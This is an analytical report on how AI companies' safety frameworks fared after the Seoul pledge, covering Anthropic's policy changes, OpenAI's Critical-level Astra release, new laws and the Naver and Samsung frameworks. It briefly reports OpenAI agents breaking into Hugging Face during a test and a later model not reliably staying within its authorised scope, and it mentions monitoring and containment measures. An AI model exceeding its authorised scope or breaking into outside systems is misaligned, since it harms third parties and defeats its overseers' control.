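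The industry's best defence is what the Frontier Model Forum has called "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". A company that commits to specific safeguards too early may choose the wrong ones. That is a good reason for some flexible language about future mitigations, but a much weaker reason for not saying who can overrule the chief executive.

### Later ratings

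FLI publishes letter grades for leading AI companies about twice a year, and safety frameworks are one of its six categories. That category has four indicators, which match SaferAI's four groups. A panel of outside experts reads the evidence and grades each company without fixed weights. SaferAI supplied some of that evidence, so agreement between the two organisations is not fully independent confirmation.

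The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December 2025, and the next edition followed in July 2026. The grades for safety frameworks were:

| Company | Signed the pledge | Published a framework | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | C- |
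| xAI | Yes | Yes | D+ | D |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not rated | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |

Among the companies without a framework, those that signed the pledge did not clearly score higher than those that didn't. Zhipu, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, both received a D- in 2026, partly because they had dedicated safety teams. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both received an F. One reviewer dismissed the safety commitments that such companies had signed as "generic".

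Like SaferAI, reviewers mainly criticized the published frameworks for having few numerical thresholds and little independent oversight. OpenAI's leaders could override its safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

Anthropic's grade improved even though one reviewer said that its retreat from its pause promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, and gave it credit for outside reviews. A framework can become more thorough and less strict at the same time, which a single letter grade can't show.

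FLI also asked companies how far they had put their frameworks into practice. Anthropic replied that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully in operation, and FLI recorded the same status for Meta. FLI listed implementation at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as still in progress. FLI says it cannot verify such claims.

The two organisations rank some companies differently. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI's panel put Google DeepMind ahead in both editions. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their narrow focus on written commitments. Google DeepMind used more discretionary language, while Meta gave more detail on how its models might contribute to a catastrophe.

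FLI has its own views on policy, and its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation had let competition take priority over safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) drew a similar lesson from the July 2026 grades, reporting that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Weak regulation may help explain why no company earned an A, but it doesn't explain the gap between Anthropic's B- and xAI's D, since both are American companies that signed the same pledge.

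## How safety frameworks were revised, tested and written into law

A safety framework places little burden on a company until one of its models becomes dangerous. Commitment IV then allows the company to go ahead only if it judges that residual risk will stay below the threshold it set. In the UK government's 2024 announcement, Yoshua Bengio particularly praised the promise to halt dangerous models.

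Decisions by two of the leading signatories tested that promise in 2026. Anthropic removed from its policy the commitment to stop whenever its safeguards fell short. OpenAI released, with restrictions, a model that reached the highest danger level in its framework. By then, governments had begun turning voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

### Anthropic's old promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the last version of the old rule. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and tied them to what a model could do. Once a model crossed the first threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to move from level 2 to level 3, which required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

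If level 3 wasn't ready in time, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights. For a more capable model still in training, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". These provisions resemble commitment IV, and Anthropic said the policy helped it satisfy the Seoul pledge.

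A footnote allowed an exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI commentary by Williams and Freund, traces how this exception grew. The 2023 policy allowed it only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened it in October 2024, five months after signing the pledge.

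Commitment IV makes no exception for what competitors do, so Anthropic's policy was already looser than the pledge when frameworks were due in February 2025.

Anthropic made two smaller changes that spring. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published when the company released Claude 4 Opus, suggested that it might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its version history, but had not highlighted it on the page. That probably satisfies the pledge's requirement to explain changes in public, though the explanation was hard to find.

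Anthropic made the second change in May 2025, the month it first activated level 3. It narrowed the security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with access to the systems that handle model weights. The company argued that so few employees could steal a model that they added little to the risk.

According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic also disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal. Few companies disclose such lapses, but part of Anthropic's remedy for the missed deadline was to extend the interval between tests from three months to six.

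### The new wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares its rule with the old rule and the pledge.

| Text | When the company may go ahead | When it must hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment IV (May 2024) | Only if it assesses that residual risk will stay below its threshold | If mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold |
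| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | If the model is far enough below the threshold, or the required safeguards are in place | If neither is true, unless the footnote about other developers applies |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | If its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide to, with reasons in a regular public report | For a "highly capable" model, if it lacks a strong safety case while well ahead of its rivals, or if its safety measures trail those of rivals that all have strong ones |

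"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, which in version 3.0 covered models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's duty to delay while well ahead also ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, but its duty to match rivals that all have strong safety measures applies with or without a lead.

Anthropic divided the rest of its old policy into two lists. The first contains measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its level 3 protections. The second contains its recommendations for the whole industry, including much stronger security for model weights. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

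Anthropic replaced the old rule with a promise of disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the risk that remains after mitigations and whether the benefits justify it. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults on policy. A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets nonbinding goals on which the company will grade itself.

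Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover, and said this clarified a freedom it already had. The Trust later gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, dropped the promise to give fully unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and required only that at least 200 employees receive them.

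### A threshold that moved

Anthropic dropped one threshold just as its models were getting near it. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

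Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with the much higher one of compressing two years of progress into one, and dropped the obligation to make an affirmative case. In July Anthropic narrowed the new threshold again. A model could now remain below it even if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research, provided that overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The company said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define.

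These events may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided the model was below the threshold, and its Risk Reports may cover similar material to the affirmative case. Nothing shows that it moved the threshold to escape a duty, though the Seoul commitments would not have prevented that.

### Why Anthropic changed course

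Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The developer that stopped also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

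In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical problems, the first of which is measurement. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The same difficulty had affected the ministers' promise of risk thresholds.

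Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, Level 3 had proved feasible for one company, but the highest security standard described by RAND, an American research organisation, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

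Williams and Freund also report the argument that if crossing a threshold triggers a very expensive safeguard or a pause, a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed one.

These are serious arguments, but the first is awkward for a Seoul signatory because the pledge was itself an attempt at collective action. The 16 companies accepted the same condition for stopping so that none would have to stop alone. Anthropic does not mention the pledge in version 3.0. It seems to have concluded that it could not count on the other signatories, which was reasonable given that several had never published a framework.

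### The critics' case

Many people had understood Anthropic's old policy as a plain promise to pause. PC Gamer quoted the company's original statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said the policy meant Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them.

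Williams and Freund, who make the most careful version of the case, think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They also think that an actual pause would have been a convincing warning, and that Anthropic won't achieve the same effect by reporting that the risk is too high and then defending the release.

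They also worry that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could now follow it in weakening them, without adding anything like Risk Reports. OpenAI had already moved some way in that direction in its April 2025 framework, where it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, the company should be campaigning harder for strong regulation. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses its redactions. It must obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a highly capable model and omits important information.

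A different complaint is about trust. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the change, includes the view that a company may be right to abandon a bad promise but should still face consequences for breaking it, because otherwise people have less reason to trust its next promise.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had every reason to claim that its own contribution to the danger was small. They preferred that Anthropic retreat openly, and noted that it had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Their view depends largely on whether the old promise would have held under pressure, which nobody can test now. But a promise with a wide exception, written by a company that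 expected to need it, was probably weaker than the public believed.

### Does the new policy still fit the pledge?

Anthropic's framework mostly meets Commitment IV on the most familiar danger, that people with basic training will build chemical or biological weapons. The company says it will maintain or improve its level 3 protections against this and expects to keep meeting its own standard, but does not guarantee it. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic lists projects it will carry out but says it cannot guarantee the level of safety on its own. It could judge the residual risk to be too high, publish that judgement and go ahead, which Commitment IV rules out.

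One possible defence for Anthropic is that the text in AGORA allows the signatories' "approaches" to all eight commitments to evolve if they explain why, and Anthropic has explained itself at length. But read literally, that clause lets a company revise even its rule for stopping, which would leave the pledge with very little content.

The other defence is that signatories may define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors". A company could therefore set its threshold by how much risk its model adds to that from models rivals have already released, and stay below it even when the total risk is very high. Anthropic has not claimed to be doing this, and it promises to report absolute risk as well.

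The fairest verdict is that version 3.0 departs from the substance of commitment IV while meeting the requirement to be open about it.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's case came up six months later and concerned a real model. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without human help:

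- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal

Earlier OpenAI models had reached only the level below, High.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, cited both the break-in and the early evidence on Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. The Seoul pledge doesn't specifically mention a company's internal use of its models, but the harm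 in this case occurred during internal testing.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

#### How the framework allowed a release

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its ratings of the risk left after mitigations with capability levels, each with required safeguards. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. "Critical" therefore describes Astra's capabilities, and OpenAI can release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

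Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring as safeguards. Encryption makes the model harder to steal, while isolation and monitoring guard against the model acting beyond its instructions. To limit misuse by customers, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

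OpenAI warned that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user might have to review a flagged action, while a flagged task stops if it comes from software that connects to Astra directly. The filters probably have some effect, since OpenAI is willing to annoy paying users this much, but false alarms don't show how many real attacks get through.

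#### Whether it fits commitment IV

In form, the release fits the pledge well. OpenAI had set a threshold in advance, tested the model, announced that the model had crossed the threshold, added safeguards and then decided that it could go ahead with the release.

The weak point is the decision on residual risk. OpenAI made it alone, as the pledge permits, and its framework sets no numerical limit on cyber risk. Outsiders can see the threshold and a list of the safeguards, but they have little basis for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

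That danger can also change after release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) updated Astra's safety documentation to add an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An always-on agent with little supervision poses different risks from a chatbot. Recording the change is in the spirit of commitment I, under which companies should consider the context in which they deploy a model.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the closest thing yet to the restraint that critics of the pledge had demanded in 2024. It is weak evidence that the pledge itself led to the decision, because the break-in at Hugging Face had given OpenAI strong reasons for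 caution, and by then California could also fine it for departing from its published framework.

### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

California's law, SB 53, is one of several measures that now ask developers for a document much like the one promised in Seoul.

| Measure | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most powerful general-purpose models; companies that sign the code write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
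| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

New York finalized its law in 2026, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have taken up a similar bill, SB 315.

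EU rules come closest to commitment IV. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security agrees to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Meta signed the Seoul pledge but declined to sign the code, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way. As under the Seoul commitments, the company makes the first judgement about risk, but in the EU the AI Office can question that judgement and the Commission can impose a fine.

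California's SB 53 regulates disclosure and leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. A large developer must explain how it sets thresholds and chooses mitigations, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or forbid releasing a model that crosses one. But SB 53 improves on the pledge in two ways. It requires frameworks to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. It also tightens the pledge's loosest clause by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

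SB 53's framework duty applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is small, at less than 0.2% of any of these companies' annual revenue.

Making a framework enforceable can also weaken it, because a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. As a result, California probably can't fine it for missing its more ambitious voluntary goals.

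#### How much the laws owe to Seoul

Williams and Freund write that the frameworks of Anthropic and the 11 companies that followed it "served as a foundation" for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic makes a similar claim, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. Neither they nor Anthropic say that legislators drew on the Seoul pledge.

National governments gave the EU's AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced their pledge, so the Act's text cannot have come from the pledge. The drafters of the code, who worked from late 2024 to July 2025, could well have used it. The Act required them to take account of "international approaches", though that instruction doesn't mention the pledge by name.

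The only clear link between the pledge and the laws is therefore their resemblance. The pledge could plausibly have influenced the laws indirectly, since most of the published frameworks appeared around the Seoul deadline, and legislators find it easier to require what most of the industry already does. But the original model was Anthropic's policy of September 2023, published eight months before the companies signed in Seoul.

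## The AI Global Forum, the Seoul AI Business Pledge and the two Korean signatories

American companies wrote most of the frameworks that legislators later drew on. South Korea's contribution is easier to see in the conference its foreign ministry held on 22 May 2024, the company pledge announced there, and the safety policies that Naver and Samsung Electronics published afterwards.

### The AI Global Forum

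The AI Global Forum took place alongside the ministers' session, at the same research institute in Seoul. Asia Business Daily listed it as running from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., with a high-level roundtable followed by expert sessions that the public could watch on YouTube. CSIS called the summit and the Forum "technically" two conferences, with mostly the same participants.

In his opening remarks, Cho said the forum aimed to give governments, companies and others a shared platform, and traced the idea to President Yoon's call in Paris in June 2023 for global digital rules. He worried that countries had started too many separate initiatives on AI. Korea was involved in several of them. It had co-hosted the Summit for Democracy that March and was due to host a meeting on military AI in September. Although the forum added another initiative, Cho hoped it would get the others moving in the same direction.

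The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, made a commercial case for safety, calling it "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). Two keynote speeches followed, both reported in The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. Marc Raibert, the founder of the robotics company Boston Dynamics, talked about robots that could help elderly and disabled people at home. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices and political deepfakes, rather than the underlying technology.

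Ng's advice is hard to reconcile with the Commitments. Under them, companies assess a frontier model before release, when nobody yet knows all the applications people will build on it.

About 70 people attended the roundtable, including the British minister Michelle Donelan and Seth Center, the acting US envoy for critical and emerging technology. Singapore sent Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, to both the summit and the Forum, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024). The fullest account of the discussion is a blog's rough translation of the Korean ministries' announcement, *‘AI Seoul Summit’ and ‘AI Global Forum’ concluded* (2024). According to that translation, participants wanted common standards that would not stifle competition, an international reporting system for advanced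 AI, and outside testing as a permanent institution.

The call for outside testing went further than the Commitments, which do not require companies to involve outsiders. But the ministries did not identify who made the suggestion, and nobody at the roundtable had to act on it.

The first afternoon session was about digital rights, which gave Korea a chance to promote its Digital Bill of Rights. Kang Do-hyun, a vice minister, said that a day earlier the government had announced 20 policy tasks based on the charter. A Polish official asked for watermarks on AI-generated content, and a policy lead at Amazon's cloud business in Korea called the charter "a kind of guardrail", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite*.

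At the time of the Bletchley summit, Korea planned to use the Forum to advance its proposal for a new UN organisation for AI, but the ministries' announcement lists no progress on it. The Forum's most concrete result was the company pledge.

### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

Fourteen companies joined the pledge, which Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, announced at the Forum. Eight of them had also signed the Commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung Electronics. The other six were Adobe, Salesforce, and the Korean companies Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. Cisco joined in August 2024.

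The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that Chinese companies signed a business statement at the Forum. No Chinese company is on the Pledge's list, so the foundation may have meant Zhipu, which signed the Commitments.

The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) follows the AI Seoul Summit's three themes. Under safety, the companies promised internal policies for finding risks, using test results during development and responding to incidents. They would "consider" the results of outside evaluations, such as those by a government's AI safety institute, "where appropriate". They would also work towards watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated content, and take measures against its use for disinformation.

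The promises on innovation are mostly about growth. The companies pledged to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, work with small firms and startups, and train people, for example through internships. On inclusivity, they agreed to join international efforts to help developing countries use and build AI. They also promised to launch services for "socially vulnerable groups" and to try to make AI suit different regions and cultures.

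| | The Commitments | The Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | 14 companies, later 15 |
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity in AI generally |
| Main task | Publish a safety framework with thresholds | Have internal risk policies and support many broader aims |
| Deadline | The French summit in February 2025 | None |
| When to stop | If mitigations cannot keep the risk below a threshold | No rule |
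| Follow-up | None required, but anyone can see whether a framework exists | None required, and little that outsiders could check |

Much of what the companies promised was already in their interest. A firm that sells AI to small businesses, hires interns and invests in its next model is keeping a good part of the Pledge without changing anything. The investment clause is also in tension with the Commitments. Google and OpenAI, for example, promised on Tuesday to stop developing a model in extreme cases and on Wednesday to keep investing in better ones. They can keep both promises as long as their safeguards work, but the promise to invest adds to the pressure on them to conclude that the safeguards are working.

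Still, the Pledge covers everyday harms, such as disinformation, that the Commitments largely omit, and more Korean companies signed it. BSA (2024), a software industry association with members among the signatories, welcomed the Pledge for building on the G7's Hiroshima Process and the UN's work on AI.

Outside groups such as METR and the Midas Project have tracked the Commitments instead. The companies set no targets in the Business Pledge, so it would be hard to judge whether one had failed to meet it. Samsung, one of the signatories, says it has fulfilled its own promises.

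### Naver's first framework

Naver runs a Korean search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. It published its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit and almost eight months before the deadline. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* described the framework as the first of its kind in South Korea.

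Four weeks is a short time to write and approve a company-wide policy, so Naver had probably started its framework before it signed the Commitments. METR's first survey, in August 2024, did not include the framework, so the later jump in METR's count slightly overstates how many companies published near the deadline.

The framework deals with two risks: loss of control, which Naver defines as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, for example to develop biological or chemical weapons.

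For loss of control, Naver sorts AI into three classes and sets a testing schedule for each:

| Class | What it includes | When Naver tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | Large systems below the frontier | No schedule |
| Frontier AI | The most capable systems that exist now or will in the next few years | Every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold |
| Future AI | Systems that do not exist yet | To be decided later |

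Naver tests its frontier models every three months, or immediately if it builds one that performs six times better than the last model tested. Naver says it can estimate performance from the computing power used in training. This estimate is convenient but rough, because a model trained with six times the computing power is not six times as capable.

The schedule specifies when Naver checks for danger, but not which tests to run or which results would be alarming. It is also unclear how much the schedule covers, since Naver calls its Korean-language model, HyperCLOVA X, "hyperscale" and the framework doesn't assign it to a class.

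For misuse, Naver asks two questions before it releases a system. Is it for general use or for a special purpose, and how much does it need safeguards? The answers lead to one of four decisions:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Release it and monitor it afterwards | Hold it back until there are additional safeguards |
| **Special purpose** | Open it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

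A public chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent would fall in the top right, and Naver would have to block that ability before launch. Naver might release a specialist chemistry tool only to authorised users, or not at all if the danger were serious enough. The weak point is that Naver never defines the line between "low" and "high".

In-house specialists discuss the risks first, a working group chooses which to raise with the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Naver also tests its models with datasets it helped build to detect bias and harmful answers in a Korean setting. In April 2024, before the summit, it held a public contest in which people tried to make language models produce harmful content. This testing is useful, and models developed elsewhere may need it more than Naver's do, but it has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

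### What changed in 2026

Naver replaced this approach with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, dated 7 July 2026, and began calling the 2024 version a "Beta". The new framework covers services, such as a search assistant or a shopping agent, whereas the old one covered models.

Naver now sorts risks into nine categories, one for each combination of three groups (users, the wider public and the businesses around its services) and three harms (physical harm, economic loss and unjust discrimination). It rates each service by its field, how widely people will use it and how much harm it could do. The riskiest services get an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards.

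Naver overhauled its AI safety framework because the challenge was no longer just to make a single model safe, according to Song Dae-seop, who leads the company's AI safety policy (Lee So-hyun, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). Naver now combines several models, some of them from other companies, in services with tens of millions of users. The same model can also be riskier in one service than in another. A shopping agent's mistake could cost the user money, for example, while a search assistant might only give a wrong answer.

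That is a good reason to check services as well as models, but not to remove checks on models, and Naver appears to have removed several. The new framework has no category for loss of control, no three-month schedule, no sixfold trigger and no box marked "do not release". A model that helped someone make a weapon would presumably still count as a threat to the public's physical safety, but Naver no longer has a specific rule for it.

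Naver explained the move to services at some length, as the Commitments require. It did not explain why it had dropped loss of control or say whether the quarterly tests continue.

The company has become more serious about safety in other respects. In March 2026 it set up an AI Safety Center, which works with the teams that build each service. The board still makes the final decisions.

### What Samsung published

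Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, told the leaders' session that "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation". Samsung later published its *AI Safety Framework*, a five-page description of how it checks AI that runs on its own devices, such as phones and home appliances. The framework is undated, but the *AI Ethics* page on Samsung's website links the framework's announcement to the Paris summit in February 2025.

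Samsung first checks the quality of its training data and the privacy risks. It then tests each model against public benchmarks for toxic language, bias and truthfulness. A separate team attacks the model in an isolated environment to find security flaws. If the team finds any, the developers retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators test again.

This is sensible quality control for consumer products. But Samsung does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or systems that escape human oversight, and sets no level of danger at which it would hold a model back.

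The company may not have been trying to. On the same web page, last updated in June 2026, it lists the framework among the ways it fulfilled the Business Pledge and does not mention the Commitments. The framework does well by the standard of the Business Pledge, which asks for internal risk policies. But its timing fits the Commitments better, because only they had a deadline, which was the Paris summit.

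Samsung could reasonably argue that the Commitments do not apply to AI small enough to run on a phone, because it is not frontier AI. That would also mean that Samsung had signed a pledge about a kind of AI it did not make, and the company should have said so.

### How both companies compare with commitments I to IV

| Commitment | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | Samsung, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: Assess risks throughout a model's life | Mostly, though it doesn't name its tests for severe risks | For services, before and after launch | Yes for ordinary faults, no for severe risks |
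| II: Set thresholds for severe risks | No clear threshold, only "low" and "high" | No clear threshold | No |
| III: Explain mitigations | Partly: limits access and blocks dangerous abilities, but has no plan to protect weights | Partly: promises safeguards suited to each service | Partly: retrains or replaces faulty models |
| IV: Stop if the risk stays too high | Can refuse to release a model, but has no rule for halting development | No explicit rule | No |

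Naver came much closer than Samsung to meeting the commitments in 2024, particularly commitment IV. But that commitment depends on commitment II. If nobody has defined a "high" need for safeguards, managers who want to launch a product can decide that the need is low. This helps explain why Naver did poorly in SaferAI's assessment, even though its framework contains a rule against release.

Naver's 2026 framework gives more detail about how the company works than the one it replaced, but is further from what Naver promised in Seoul. Counting which companies have frameworks would not reveal this change, since Naver has had one throughout.

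### The Korean companies that did not sign

LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao all joined the Business Pledge but not the Commitments, and it is unclear why. They may have thought their models were not advanced enough to count as frontier AI, although this did not stop Samsung from joining. The British and Korean governments may have approached only some companies. Or the four may have been willing to make voluntary promises, but not to accept a deadline or a condition for stopping.

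The Business Pledge has a weak link to the Commitments. Its signatories "recognize" several earlier texts, including the Commitments, and promise to work "in line with these initiatives". A generous reader could take this to mean that LG or Kakao should follow the same principles as Naver, but this would be very hard to enforce because the Business Pledge does not require them to publish a safety framework.

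### Who was behind them

The Forum was more clearly Korean in origin than anything else at the summit. Korea announced at Bletchley that it planned to hold the event, its foreign ministry organised it, and Cho linked it to a speech by his president. It is less clear what became of the suggestions on testing and reporting.

Korea probably proposed the Business Pledge too. Its science minister announced it, and the text follows the three-part agenda that Korean officials had promoted. No drafter has been named, and the cautious wording on outside evaluations suggests that the companies had some influence. Cisco joined three months later, but the signatories did not agree to meet again or report on their progress.

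The companies wrote the two safety frameworks themselves. Naver's first framework had models tested every three months, the same interval Anthropic used at the time, which Naver may have borrowed or chosen independently. Its second framework draws more on Korean law. Naver cites the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, as a reason for the revision and uses the law's definition of "high-impact" AI to decide which services need the closest attention.

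## The international network of AI safety institutes

The Statement of Intent annexed to the Seoul Declaration led to a network of ten members that was still meeting and publishing in 2026. The statement addressed the difficulty of checking companies' own tests. Naver and Samsung, like most companies, test their own models and judge the results themselves. Governments can check this work only if they employ people who know how to test a model, and the results are hard to compare if every government tests differently.

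### What the leaders intended

The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) is about a page long. In its last paragraph, the leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They didn't name the partners or say who would run the network. Germany and Italy signed the Statement but were not among the network's ten founding members six months later. Kenya was a founding member, although it had not signed.

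The leaders listed steps that they "may" take together:

- share information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitor harms and safety incidents
- exchange evaluations and data sets, or create them jointly
- set up shared technical resources
- strengthen each other's capacity for research and testing
- promote good security practices in research

The first and third items on the list were qualified with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A government could have done none of the things on the list and still kept its word. The leaders did not create a secretariat, set a budget or give a date. They said they intended to report progress, but did not say to whom.

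In the Statement of Intent, the leaders also acknowledged the British chair's statement on safety testing from Bletchley, where Britain had already raised the subject with the same group.

### Two governments claim the launch

On the summit's first day, the UK government announced the network in a press release after the leaders' session, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

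| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What was new | Leaders had agreed to work together to launch a network | The Commerce Department would "help launch" a network |
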